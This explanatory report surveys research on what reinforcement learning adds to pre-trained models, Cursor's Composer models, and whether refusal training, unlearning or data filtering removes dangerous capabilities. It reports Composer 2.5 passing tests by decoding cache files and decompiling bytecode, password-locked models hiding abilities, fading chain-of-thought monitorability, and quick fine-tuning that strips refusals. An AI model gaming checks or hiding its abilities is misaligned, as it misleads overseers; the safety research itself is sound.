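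In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue that the order of the stages matters more than their length. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained some copies directly with reinforcement learning, some with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and some with both, fine-tuning first.

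Reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning worked very early in pre-training. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on grade-school maths from about 2% to about 18%, although the reported figures leave out early runs that failed to improve. It also raised pass@32, the share of questions solved in at least one of 32 attempts. In the usual order, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@32 substantially, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised single-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a model that has already studied solutions to the training questions has little left to discover from those questions. They conclude that narrowing is largely an effect of the supervised stage.

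This explanation may not hold generally, for two reasons. Their largest k is 32, and many of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed only at larger values. Yue and colleagues' maths models also had no separate supervised stage, yet their curves still crossed. The two results could be consistent if the undisclosed maths in Qwen's pre-training data had the same effect as supervised fine-tuning. Checking this would require repeating Yue and colleagues' test on a large base model whose pre-training data is known.

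In their other experiments, direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder competition problems. Mixing another 10 billion tokens of maths-heavy text into pre-training made the gains from reinforcement learning much larger. A model four times bigger, pre-trained on the original text, scored higher but gained no more from it. The base model's pass@k was a good predictor of its pass@k after training. Variety in the examples also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning on about 23 different solutions to each problem beat direct reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 attempts, but it lowered scores on subjects other than maths, which direct reinforcement learning left almost unchanged.

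### Training on the problems a model fails

Most of these runs use an algorithm called GRPO, which has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. If attempt i earns a reward r_i of 1 or 0, the push it receives in training is proportional to

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation, with a tiny constant added so that the division always works. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and every A_i is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems at the edge of a model's ability therefore teach it nothing.

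With groups of eight attempts, a problem the model solves half the time produces a useful group 99% of the time. That rate falls to about 8% for a problem it solves 1% of the time, and to about one group in 1,250 for a problem it solves once in 10,000 attempts. Ordinary training is therefore driven mostly by problems the model already solves some of the time. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found in a small artificial world that the expected number of groups with at least one success determined whether reinforcement learning only sharpened old behavior or discovered a new action.

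The choice of training problems seems to cause some of the narrowing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts during ordinary training. The model became able to solve some problems but lost the ability to solve others. When training used only problems with no success in the first eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's, while training on problems with more early successes could lower it. A problem with no success in eight attempts can still have a success rate of several percent, so later rounds had some correct answers to reward.

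In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems that their model could barely solve or not quite solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions, and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five starting models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method is useful, but it is a poor test of what reinforcement learning adds by itself, because the solutions came from outside. Yue and colleagues had already shown with distilled models that outside solutions help.

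*MATH-Beyond* (2025) is a benchmark of problems that base models fail in 1,024 attempts. Given the same number of attempts, models trained by reinforcement learning solved only a modest share of the problems their own base models had failed. Two Qwen3 models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions solved 59% and 66%. Some of a modest score may be luck. A base model with a 1-in-2,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 1,024 times in a row 60% of the time, and would have a 40% chance of solving it in another 1,024 attempts. A fair comparison has to correct for this, as Yang's measure of reach does by subtracting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model failed.

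*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the clearest case of reinforcement learning taking a full-size pre-trained model past its starting point. In a task designed for the study, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time. They gave the gates meaningless names so the model couldn't use what it knew about logic. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits short enough to finish within the length limit. On longer circuits, where this method would take too many tokens, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts.

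Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, but the model learned to merge several removals into one valid step. With 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four levels of increasing difficulty. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

Yang would probably count much of this as finishing, since the starting model could presumably have solved the longer circuits if allowed to write more. Abdulsalam and colleagues call it building a new procedure from weak ingredients. Both descriptions fit, because the starting model could do every separate step but never used the merged step, and under the length limit that difference determined whether a model succeeded.

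### Tasks with many turns

The evidence that reinforcement learning adds capabilities looks stronger when a model works as an agent, taking an action, reading the result and then deciding what to do next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction in each. On ordinary maths problems, the base and trained models' results converged as attempts increased. On tasks that need several uses of a tool, the trained model could do things the base model could not. Most of the improvement was in how the agent used the information it found, and little was in what it searched for.

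*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained models stayed ahead of the original models at every number of attempts tested, across three algorithms and several model families. The tasks included multi-turn coding and FrozenLake, a game about finding a safe path across ice. In *KARL* (2026), reinforcement learning on GLM 4.5 Air produced a search agent whose best of two attempts beat the original model's best of 16. The agent also solved some questions that the original model had failed, even though the team had removed such questions from the training set. Tools can also change the result in maths. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports gains of over 10% on AIME problems in both average accuracy and pass@k.

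Some of this may be the same sharpening, spread over more steps. Suppose a task takes 20 turns, the base model gets each turn right 80% of the time, and training raises this to 95%. The base model then completes the task in 1.2% of attempts and the trained model in 36%. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 17% for the base model and 99.9% for the trained model. The base model would need about 600 attempts to match the trained model's 16, and few teams sample that many because long attempts are expensive. A trained agent that stays ahead at every k up to 16 may therefore have only become more reliable at each turn. Users would not run the base model 600 times, so for them it makes no difference whether the agent learned anything else.

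### Which models and tasks the results cover

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, estimate that about two thirds of studies on maths and code emphasise gains on a single attempt, while about a third report gains in pass@k (success within k attempts). That third is too large to dismiss as error. The survey finds gains in pass@k under fairly specific conditions: the reward must be accurate, the task must have several steps that a checker can grade along the way, and the base model must be neither very weak nor nearly perfect at the task.

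On maths and coding problems like those in their earlier training, tests of open-weight models of roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters have consistently found that reinforcement learning makes the model finish in time, present its answer properly and get it right more often, but that repeated sampling from the starting model finds most of the same solutions. For puzzles with unfamiliar rules, tasks with many turns, and training aimed at problems the model nearly always fails, reinforcement learning has often raised success at every number of attempts tested. This is good evidence that the capability was out of practical reach before, but weaker evidence that it was absent, since the largest tests stopped at about a thousand attempts.

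The tests are much weaker evidence about the strongest commercial models. Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter coding model had 832 steps of reinforcement learning on 12,000 problems, and frontier developers use far more. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model from a larger run would overtake the base model. In Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, performance jumped late in training, so a short run that shows no new skill is also weak evidence about a long one. To make the same comparison for a leading commercial model, outside researchers would need the version from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release.

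## What the records of deployed models show

Commercial releases can fill part of the gap that the academic tests leave. When a company sells two products built on the same starting model, comparing their scores gives rough evidence of what the later training changed. The evidence is rough because companies seldom change only one thing between releases, and they usually run the tests themselves and choose which results to publish.

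The best-documented case is Cursor, a company whose coding tool lets an AI agent read, edit and run a programmer's files. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the tool Grok Build in November, as Engadget reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying which model it had started from. Users identified it as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed this in a congratulatory post, reproduced in Willison (2026), and said Cursor had access through an authorized commercial partnership. The Indian Express (*Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026) quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss". It also quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, saying that the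 base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training. The first was mid-training, which Cursor calls continued pre-training, on a large data mix that was mostly code. Most of this phase used passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter stretch used passages of up to 256,000 tokens, and then came a little supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The second phase was large-scale reinforcement learning in a close copy of the environment Cursor's customers use, with rewards for better code.

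The table compares the result with its starting model and a leading commercial model. The scores are percentages from Cursor's own test setup, with the developers' self-reported scores in brackets.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

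The size of the gain depends a lot on the test. On CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' sessions, Composer 2 beat Kimi by 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug-fixing tasks, it was 8.6 points ahead in Cursor's setup but only 0.7 points ahead of the score Moonshot reports for Kimi. CursorBench is the test that most closely resembles Composer 2's reinforcement learning. Its requests are short and vague, with a median length of 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines for the public bug-fixing tests. Much of the 25-point gain probably comes from how well Composer 2 fits Cursor's tools and the way its users write requests. That fit matters a lot to customers, but it is weaker evidence of general programming ability.

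Kimi K2.5 was also not strictly a base model. It already solved over a third of the CursorBench tasks, so Moonshot had evidently trained it to work as an agent. The comparison therefore shows what Cursor added to Moonshot's finished model, and the quarter of the compute attributed to the base presumably includes any reinforcement learning Moonshot did.

Cursor's research team also reports that average performance and best-of-K performance (the best result in K attempts) both rose throughout reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign that training did more than reweight solutions the model could already find. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite on maths. Cursor's evidence is useful because few public runs are this large, but greater reliability at each step could produce the same rise, as in other multi-step tasks.

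### More training on the same checkpoint

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 and this time named the base model at launch. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the model was built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, with 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute budget to its own additional training and reinforcement learning.

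If Cursor counted compute the same way both times, its own training used about 3 times the base model's compute for Composer 2 and about 5.7 times for Composer 2.5, nearly twice as much. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 73.7% to 79.8%, so the failure rate fell by almost a quarter. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a revised version of CursorBench, so its score isn't directly comparable with Composer 2's 61.3% on the earlier version.

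Commercial evidence is rarely cleaner than this, because both versions started from the same model. It shows that further training could still improve a 2026 open-weight model a good deal. But Cursor also changed its methods between the two versions, and neither percentage separates continued pre-training from reinforcement learning, so we can't tell which part of the later training produced the improvement.

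The synthetic tasks also show why a higher reward can mislead. Cursor needed harder tasks because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. But Composer 2.5 sometimes found other ways to pass. It once decoded a leftover Python cache file to recover a deleted function's signature, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor says its monitoring tools caught these cases. Reverse-engineering a cache file is arguably an impressive capability, but the task was meant to teach a different one.

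### What the base model contributed

Before choosing Kimi, Cursor compared it with two other open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It tested each on knowledge of programming libraries, on keeping track of a file through many edits, and on predicting the text of Cursor's private codebase. It ignored scores on agent benchmarks because it expected to develop agentic abilities itself through reinforcement learning, which in its experience changes them so much that early scores predict the final result poorly.

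It also tested whether better prediction after pre-training leads to better performance in reinforcement learning. The team gave copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of continued pre-training on code. Each copy then went through a short round of supervised fine-tuning and an identical reinforcement learning run. The copies with lower loss on Cursor's codebase earned higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

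This tests the counterfactual question directly, since only the earlier training varied. But it compared only three versions of one model, which already knew a lot of code. Because every run stopped after a fixed number of steps, it also measured how fast a model learns more than how well it could eventually perform. Cursor's choice of model suggests the relationship is not a reliable guide across model families. DeepSeek V3.2 predicted the codebase best, with a total loss of 11.75 million against Kimi's 13.81 million, and was also better at tracking edits. Cursor still chose Kimi, which answered 83.2% of the library questions correctly against DeepSeek's 68.9% and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

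Cursor then stopped relying on other companies' base models. In May it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times the total compute. The Decoder reported in *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* that by June Cursor's co-founder was putting the figure at ten to twenty times that of earlier Cursor models. This investment suggests that Cursor thought the base mattered, but the company also wanted a model that was good at more than coding, had been criticized for using a Chinese base, and now had access to SpaceX's chips.

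The joint releases that followed are harder to interpret. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data and then with reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Cursor left out the model's CursorBench score because an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase had accidentally got into the training data, giving the model an advantage of unknown size. For Grok 4.6, engineers trained the previous model for longer, partly on AI-generated data meant to improve its reasoning, and then ran supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Grok 4.7 had a new, larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as 37.6%, against 20.3% for Grok 4.6. Because both training stages changed at once, and Cursor ran the newer model at a higher effort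 setting, nobody outside the two companies can tell how much each change contributed to the 17-point gain.

### OpenAI's reasoning models and the price of reinforcement learning

OpenAI's reasoning models may be a larger example of several products built on one base model. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Oxford researcher Toby Ord writes that OpenAI increased pre-training about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, and OpenAI soon retired it. Developers turned instead to applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pre-trained models. On this account, reinforcement learning explains most of the difference between successive models that share a base.

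That claim comes from outside analysis, and OpenAI's chief scientist confirms only the general approach. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes the company's 2023 work on reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". This fits the elicitation view but doesn't identify which products had the same base. OpenAI has since released data on its models' perplexity over time, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Perplexity is prediction loss expressed as a number of choices, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If the data cover base models, two products built on the same one should have the same perplexity, so outsiders could check the claim.

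Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare two ways of raising a score: training the model with more reinforcement learning, or using more compute when the model is run, by letting it write more reasoning before it answers. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more compute at the time of use takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, by the same pattern, matching the gain from 10 times more compute at the time of use would take about 100 times more reinforcement learning.

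Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training costs. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. If it already uses three times as much, the same increase raises the total nearly eightfold. Ord concludes that further gains will have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model.

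Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the framing is useful but that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. If it fell tenfold a year, an answer that needed 100 times more compute would cost the same in two years as an answer does today. Epoch AI also points out that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. This second objection is more serious for the 10,000-fold figure, which is extrapolated from a few models made by one company.

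Composer 2 also fits poorly with Ord's conclusion. Its answers are about as long as those of other models, and completing a CursorBench task with it costs about as much as with smaller models, or with larger models on low-effort settings. Cursor penalized length during training. The penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the model is quick on easy requests but can still think for longer on hard ones. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise a score without making answers much longer, at least in one specialized field where the developer controls the tools.

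### Reasoning without writing it down

If much of what reinforcement learning teaches is how to use written reasoning, testing models without it should reveal more of what pre-training contributed. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models reason without a written chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, and how well they can control what they write in one. They ran these tests because developers partly rely on reading the chain of thought to notice when a model is about to do something harmful.

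The two measures responded to different stages of training. Reasoning without writing improved as the base model's perplexity fell, and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. These results are consistent with pre-training largely setting how much a model can work out without writing, and reinforcement learning shaping how it uses written reasoning. That would also explain why Ord finds the gains from reinforcement learning so closely tied to longer reasoning.

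The finding is limited evidence about capability in general. Few people use a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, and such a test would miss an ability that appears only over thousands of written steps. The OpenAI team calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as developers scale them up. According to their evidence, progress in either stage of training contributes to this.

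### Why a share of compute is not a share of capability

According to Cursor's figures, Cursor used 75% of the compute that went into Composer 2 and Moonshot used 25%. These shares don't measure how much each company contributed to the model's abilities, although EU guidance uses compute to help decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. If Cursor had found a way to produce exactly the same model with half as much compute of its own, its share would have fallen to 60%, but the model's abilities would have been the same.

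Compute shares also depend on whether mid-training is counted with pre-training or with fine-tuning. In the public record of Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning used roughly 22% of the chip time, including the extra 21-day run. That figure counts mid-training with pre-training. Cursor's 75% counts it with fine-tuning, because Cursor did the mid-training itself.

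Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute for the amount of information it supplies. A single attempt at a long coding task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point of a mistake. If the model tried to call a tool that didn't exist, the training inserted a reminder of the available tools at that step and moved the model toward what it would have done with the reminder.

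The stages multiply each other's effects. Suppose a base model solves 5% of a set of tasks, and reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of success by 20. The trained model solves 51%. If better pre-training had raised the base model's rate to 10%, the same reinforcement learning would take it to 69%. The better pre-training adds 5 points before reinforcement learning and 18 points after it, and no accounting rule can determine which stage the extra 13 points belong to.

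To measure how much the base model contributes at commercial scale, a developer would have to give a clearly worse base the same later training, and no developer has published that experiment. Cursor considered three candidate bases but reports full-scale reinforcement learning on only one, Kimi K2.5.

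## Whether late training can remove a dangerous capability

Nobody can say exactly how much of a commercial model's ability comes from its base model, but a developer who finds a dangerous ability still has to decide when in training to deal with it. Most do so late, by training the model to refuse. If refusal training changes only the model's propensity to use the ability, and not the ability itself, someone could undo it by fine-tuning the model again, which should take much less training than teaching the model the subject. The same reasoning applies to unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model.

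Whether late training removes a dangerous capability or only suppresses it matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall a downloaded copy. If the capability is only suppressed, a model trained to hide or forget a subject should recover it with much less fine-tuning than a model that never learned it, which researchers can test.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models on 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama 2 7B opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave a harmful answer to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1% without any further training. Pre-training text contains many refusals, so a base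 model usually continues to refuse once its reply begins with a refusal.

Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely, and it seems to have done largely that here. On harmful answers, the chat and base models' predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When a reply already began by complying with the request, the chat model's chance of continuing with harmful content rose from near zero to more than half.

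Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train refusals. People who write example refusals don't write replies that start to help and then stop. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, almost no harmful openings are left to penalize.

Fine-tuning can quickly undo such refusals. After six update steps on a small set of harmful examples, the chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most in the first few tokens. Six steps are far too few to teach a model much about the 11 kinds of harm in the test, so most of the knowledge behind the answers must already have been in the model, under something like the thin wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in small models. The result is better evidence of the model's willingness to give harmful answers than of its competence,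 though, because GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful, not whether their instructions would work.

Developers can extend refusals beyond the opening of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, which made it more robust to several kinds of prompt and sampling manipulation. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training order that suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard preference training, and most of that advantage lasted well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models have an internal signal of whether their own answer is harmful. The signal gets clearer as the answer continues, and inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn brings it out.

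These methods make it harder to talk a model out of refusing, but they still train a propensity. Qi and colleagues also designed a defense that limits how far fine-tuning can shift the first few tokens of a response. It can help a company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' data, but someone who has downloaded the model can fine-tune it without the limit.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Representation misdirection, a widely used method, trains a model so that text on the unwanted topic scrambles its internal activity, while its activity on other text stays much the same. Circuit breaking, a related method, changes the model's activity on harmful text so that it points in a direction unrelated to the original one.

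After unlearning, a model can seem to have less knowledge of a subject than one never trained on it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It compared a model unlearned with representation misdirection to models pre-trained on data from which medical text had been removed. The unlearned model started with much larger errors on medical text than the filtered models. When all of them were fine-tuned on medical papers, the unlearned model's errors fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

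Recovery of this kind is slightly ambiguous, because a model fine-tuned on medical papers may be learning medicine afresh. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, avoided this ambiguity by fine-tuning models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Circuit breaking had hidden the models' knowledge of biological threats, and this unrelated training rapidly brought it back. The encyclopedia text didn't teach the subject, so the knowledge had been in the models all along.

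### Leaving the knowledge out of pre-training

O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model resists fine-tuning better if it never learns a dangerous subject. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, and others on a filtered version of the same data.

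The filter had two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of specialist terms, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed with very little computing. A small classifier, trained on examples labeled by experts, could then identify which of the rest were actually about biological threats. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

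In practice, the team often skipped the second stage to be safe. Its strong filter removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of pre-training documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. Its weak filter did the same in pre-training, but in mid-training it used the classifier and removed 5% of documents. Both filters removed many harmless documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a version that shows the model one answer at a time. On that version the filtered models scored no better than chance. On ordinary multiple choice they did worse than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking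 lowered scores slightly more. The filtered models did not score noticeably lower on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The team fine-tuned each model on up to 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted topics, over about 10,000 update steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, and were more than ten times as resistant as models given safeguards after pre-training, which were circuit breaking with and without an added form of adversarial training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

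The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination of them held up when someone fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with each question. This weakness matters more as models get search tools, although a person with the same search tool could often find the information without the model.

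The resistance is also modest in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about one part in 1,800 of the models' pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more for little extra money. They think good data would be harder to get, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That is a reasonable argument for specialist knowledge, but the difficulty of getting data protects a model only until someone collects and shares it.

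The models were also weak for their size, and the team tested only factual knowledge. Earlier studies of behaviors such as toxic language found that filtering sometimes made models less robust after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. They also added false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this did not help and often raised the models' scores on the test.

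### Larger and later tests

Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. At the largest size, a model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. For whole-document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging because larger models could have been better at learning a subject from whatever the filter missed.

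Their fine-tuning results favor removing tokens over the usual method of filtering whole documents. The model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned 1.8-billion-parameter model, while the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. They also found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. After refusal training, the model without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused medical and ordinary questions at similar rates.

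Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the pre-training data and added active suppression. Every 50 steps of pre-training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Models with 1 billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering followed by unlearning, and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject, but harmed it much less there than in medicine.

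The strongest challenge comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Performance on viral proteins fell, more so in larger models, while performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then recovered almost all of the lost performance. Fine-tuning the largest model cost $47 to $79 in rented computing.

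They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Recovery took at least three times as much computing at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, so the computing required could become an obstacle for much larger models. But O'Brien and colleagues were counting on suitable data being hard to get, and viral protein sequences are mostly public.

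| What the filter removed | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning | Share of pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, 6.9B language model | Answering exam questions | Resisted up to 305 million tokens | 0.055% |
| Medicine, 1B language model | Predicting medical papers | Recovered after 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Medicine, same size, with suppression | Predicting medical papers | Recovered after 2.09 million | 0.01% |
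| Viral proteins, 3B protein model | Predicting viral proteins | Recovered within 1.4 billion | 0.44% |

The shares in the last column vary almost a thousandfold, partly because the studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, which probably takes less text than learning enough facts to answer exam questions. At the two largest sizes Glarou and Jaggi tested, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one, even after it had caught up at predicting medical papers. A claim that a filter withstands a certain number of tokens therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

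### What developers say they filter

Several large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, have said that they filter harmful content from pre-training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, as of 2025 none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) criticizes model cards, the documents that developers publish with a model, for the same lack of detail. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific than most. It lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content among the material removed, and defers filtering for individual harms until future models.

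*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that for gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, the company reused the filters for chemical, biological and nuclear hazards that it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored about the same on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After removing refusals from both, they found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology.

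Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. The case is a weak test of filtering because half of the biology data remained, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their word list flagged. It does show that a developer's claim to have "filtered" its data gives little information by itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defenses for open-weight models but advises developers to combine it with others.

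### Testing for the worst case

If refusals can hide an ability, testing the model as released mainly measures the behavior it tends to show. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. That score doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who had removed the refusals, so a developer who wants to know has to remove them too.

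In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning reliably reveals a model's hidden abilities. To know which abilities were hidden, they trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

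A few good demonstrations were usually enough to recover most of the hidden performance. In coding and maths, one worked example was often enough. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

The results were less reliable without good demonstrations. Rewarding correct answers instead recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but much less in maths, where the weak model that the locked model was imitating almost never got an answer right, so there was little to reward. Demonstrations from a mediocre model only partly restored performance. This matters for testing a very capable model, because the people or models writing the demonstrations may be less able than it is. The test could then understate what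 the model can do without anyone noticing.

Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for other reasons. Their lock came from a short round of fine-tuning, and small models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock. So recovering an ability is strong evidence that a model has it, but failing to recover one is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

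Wallace and colleagues applied the idea to a real release. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to bring the refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, close to zero without hurting its general abilities. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity and, with access to a web browser, in biology.

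The biology scores of gpt-oss rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point. SecureBio, an outside group, found the two models about equal, with gpt-oss 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's open-weight R1. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level.

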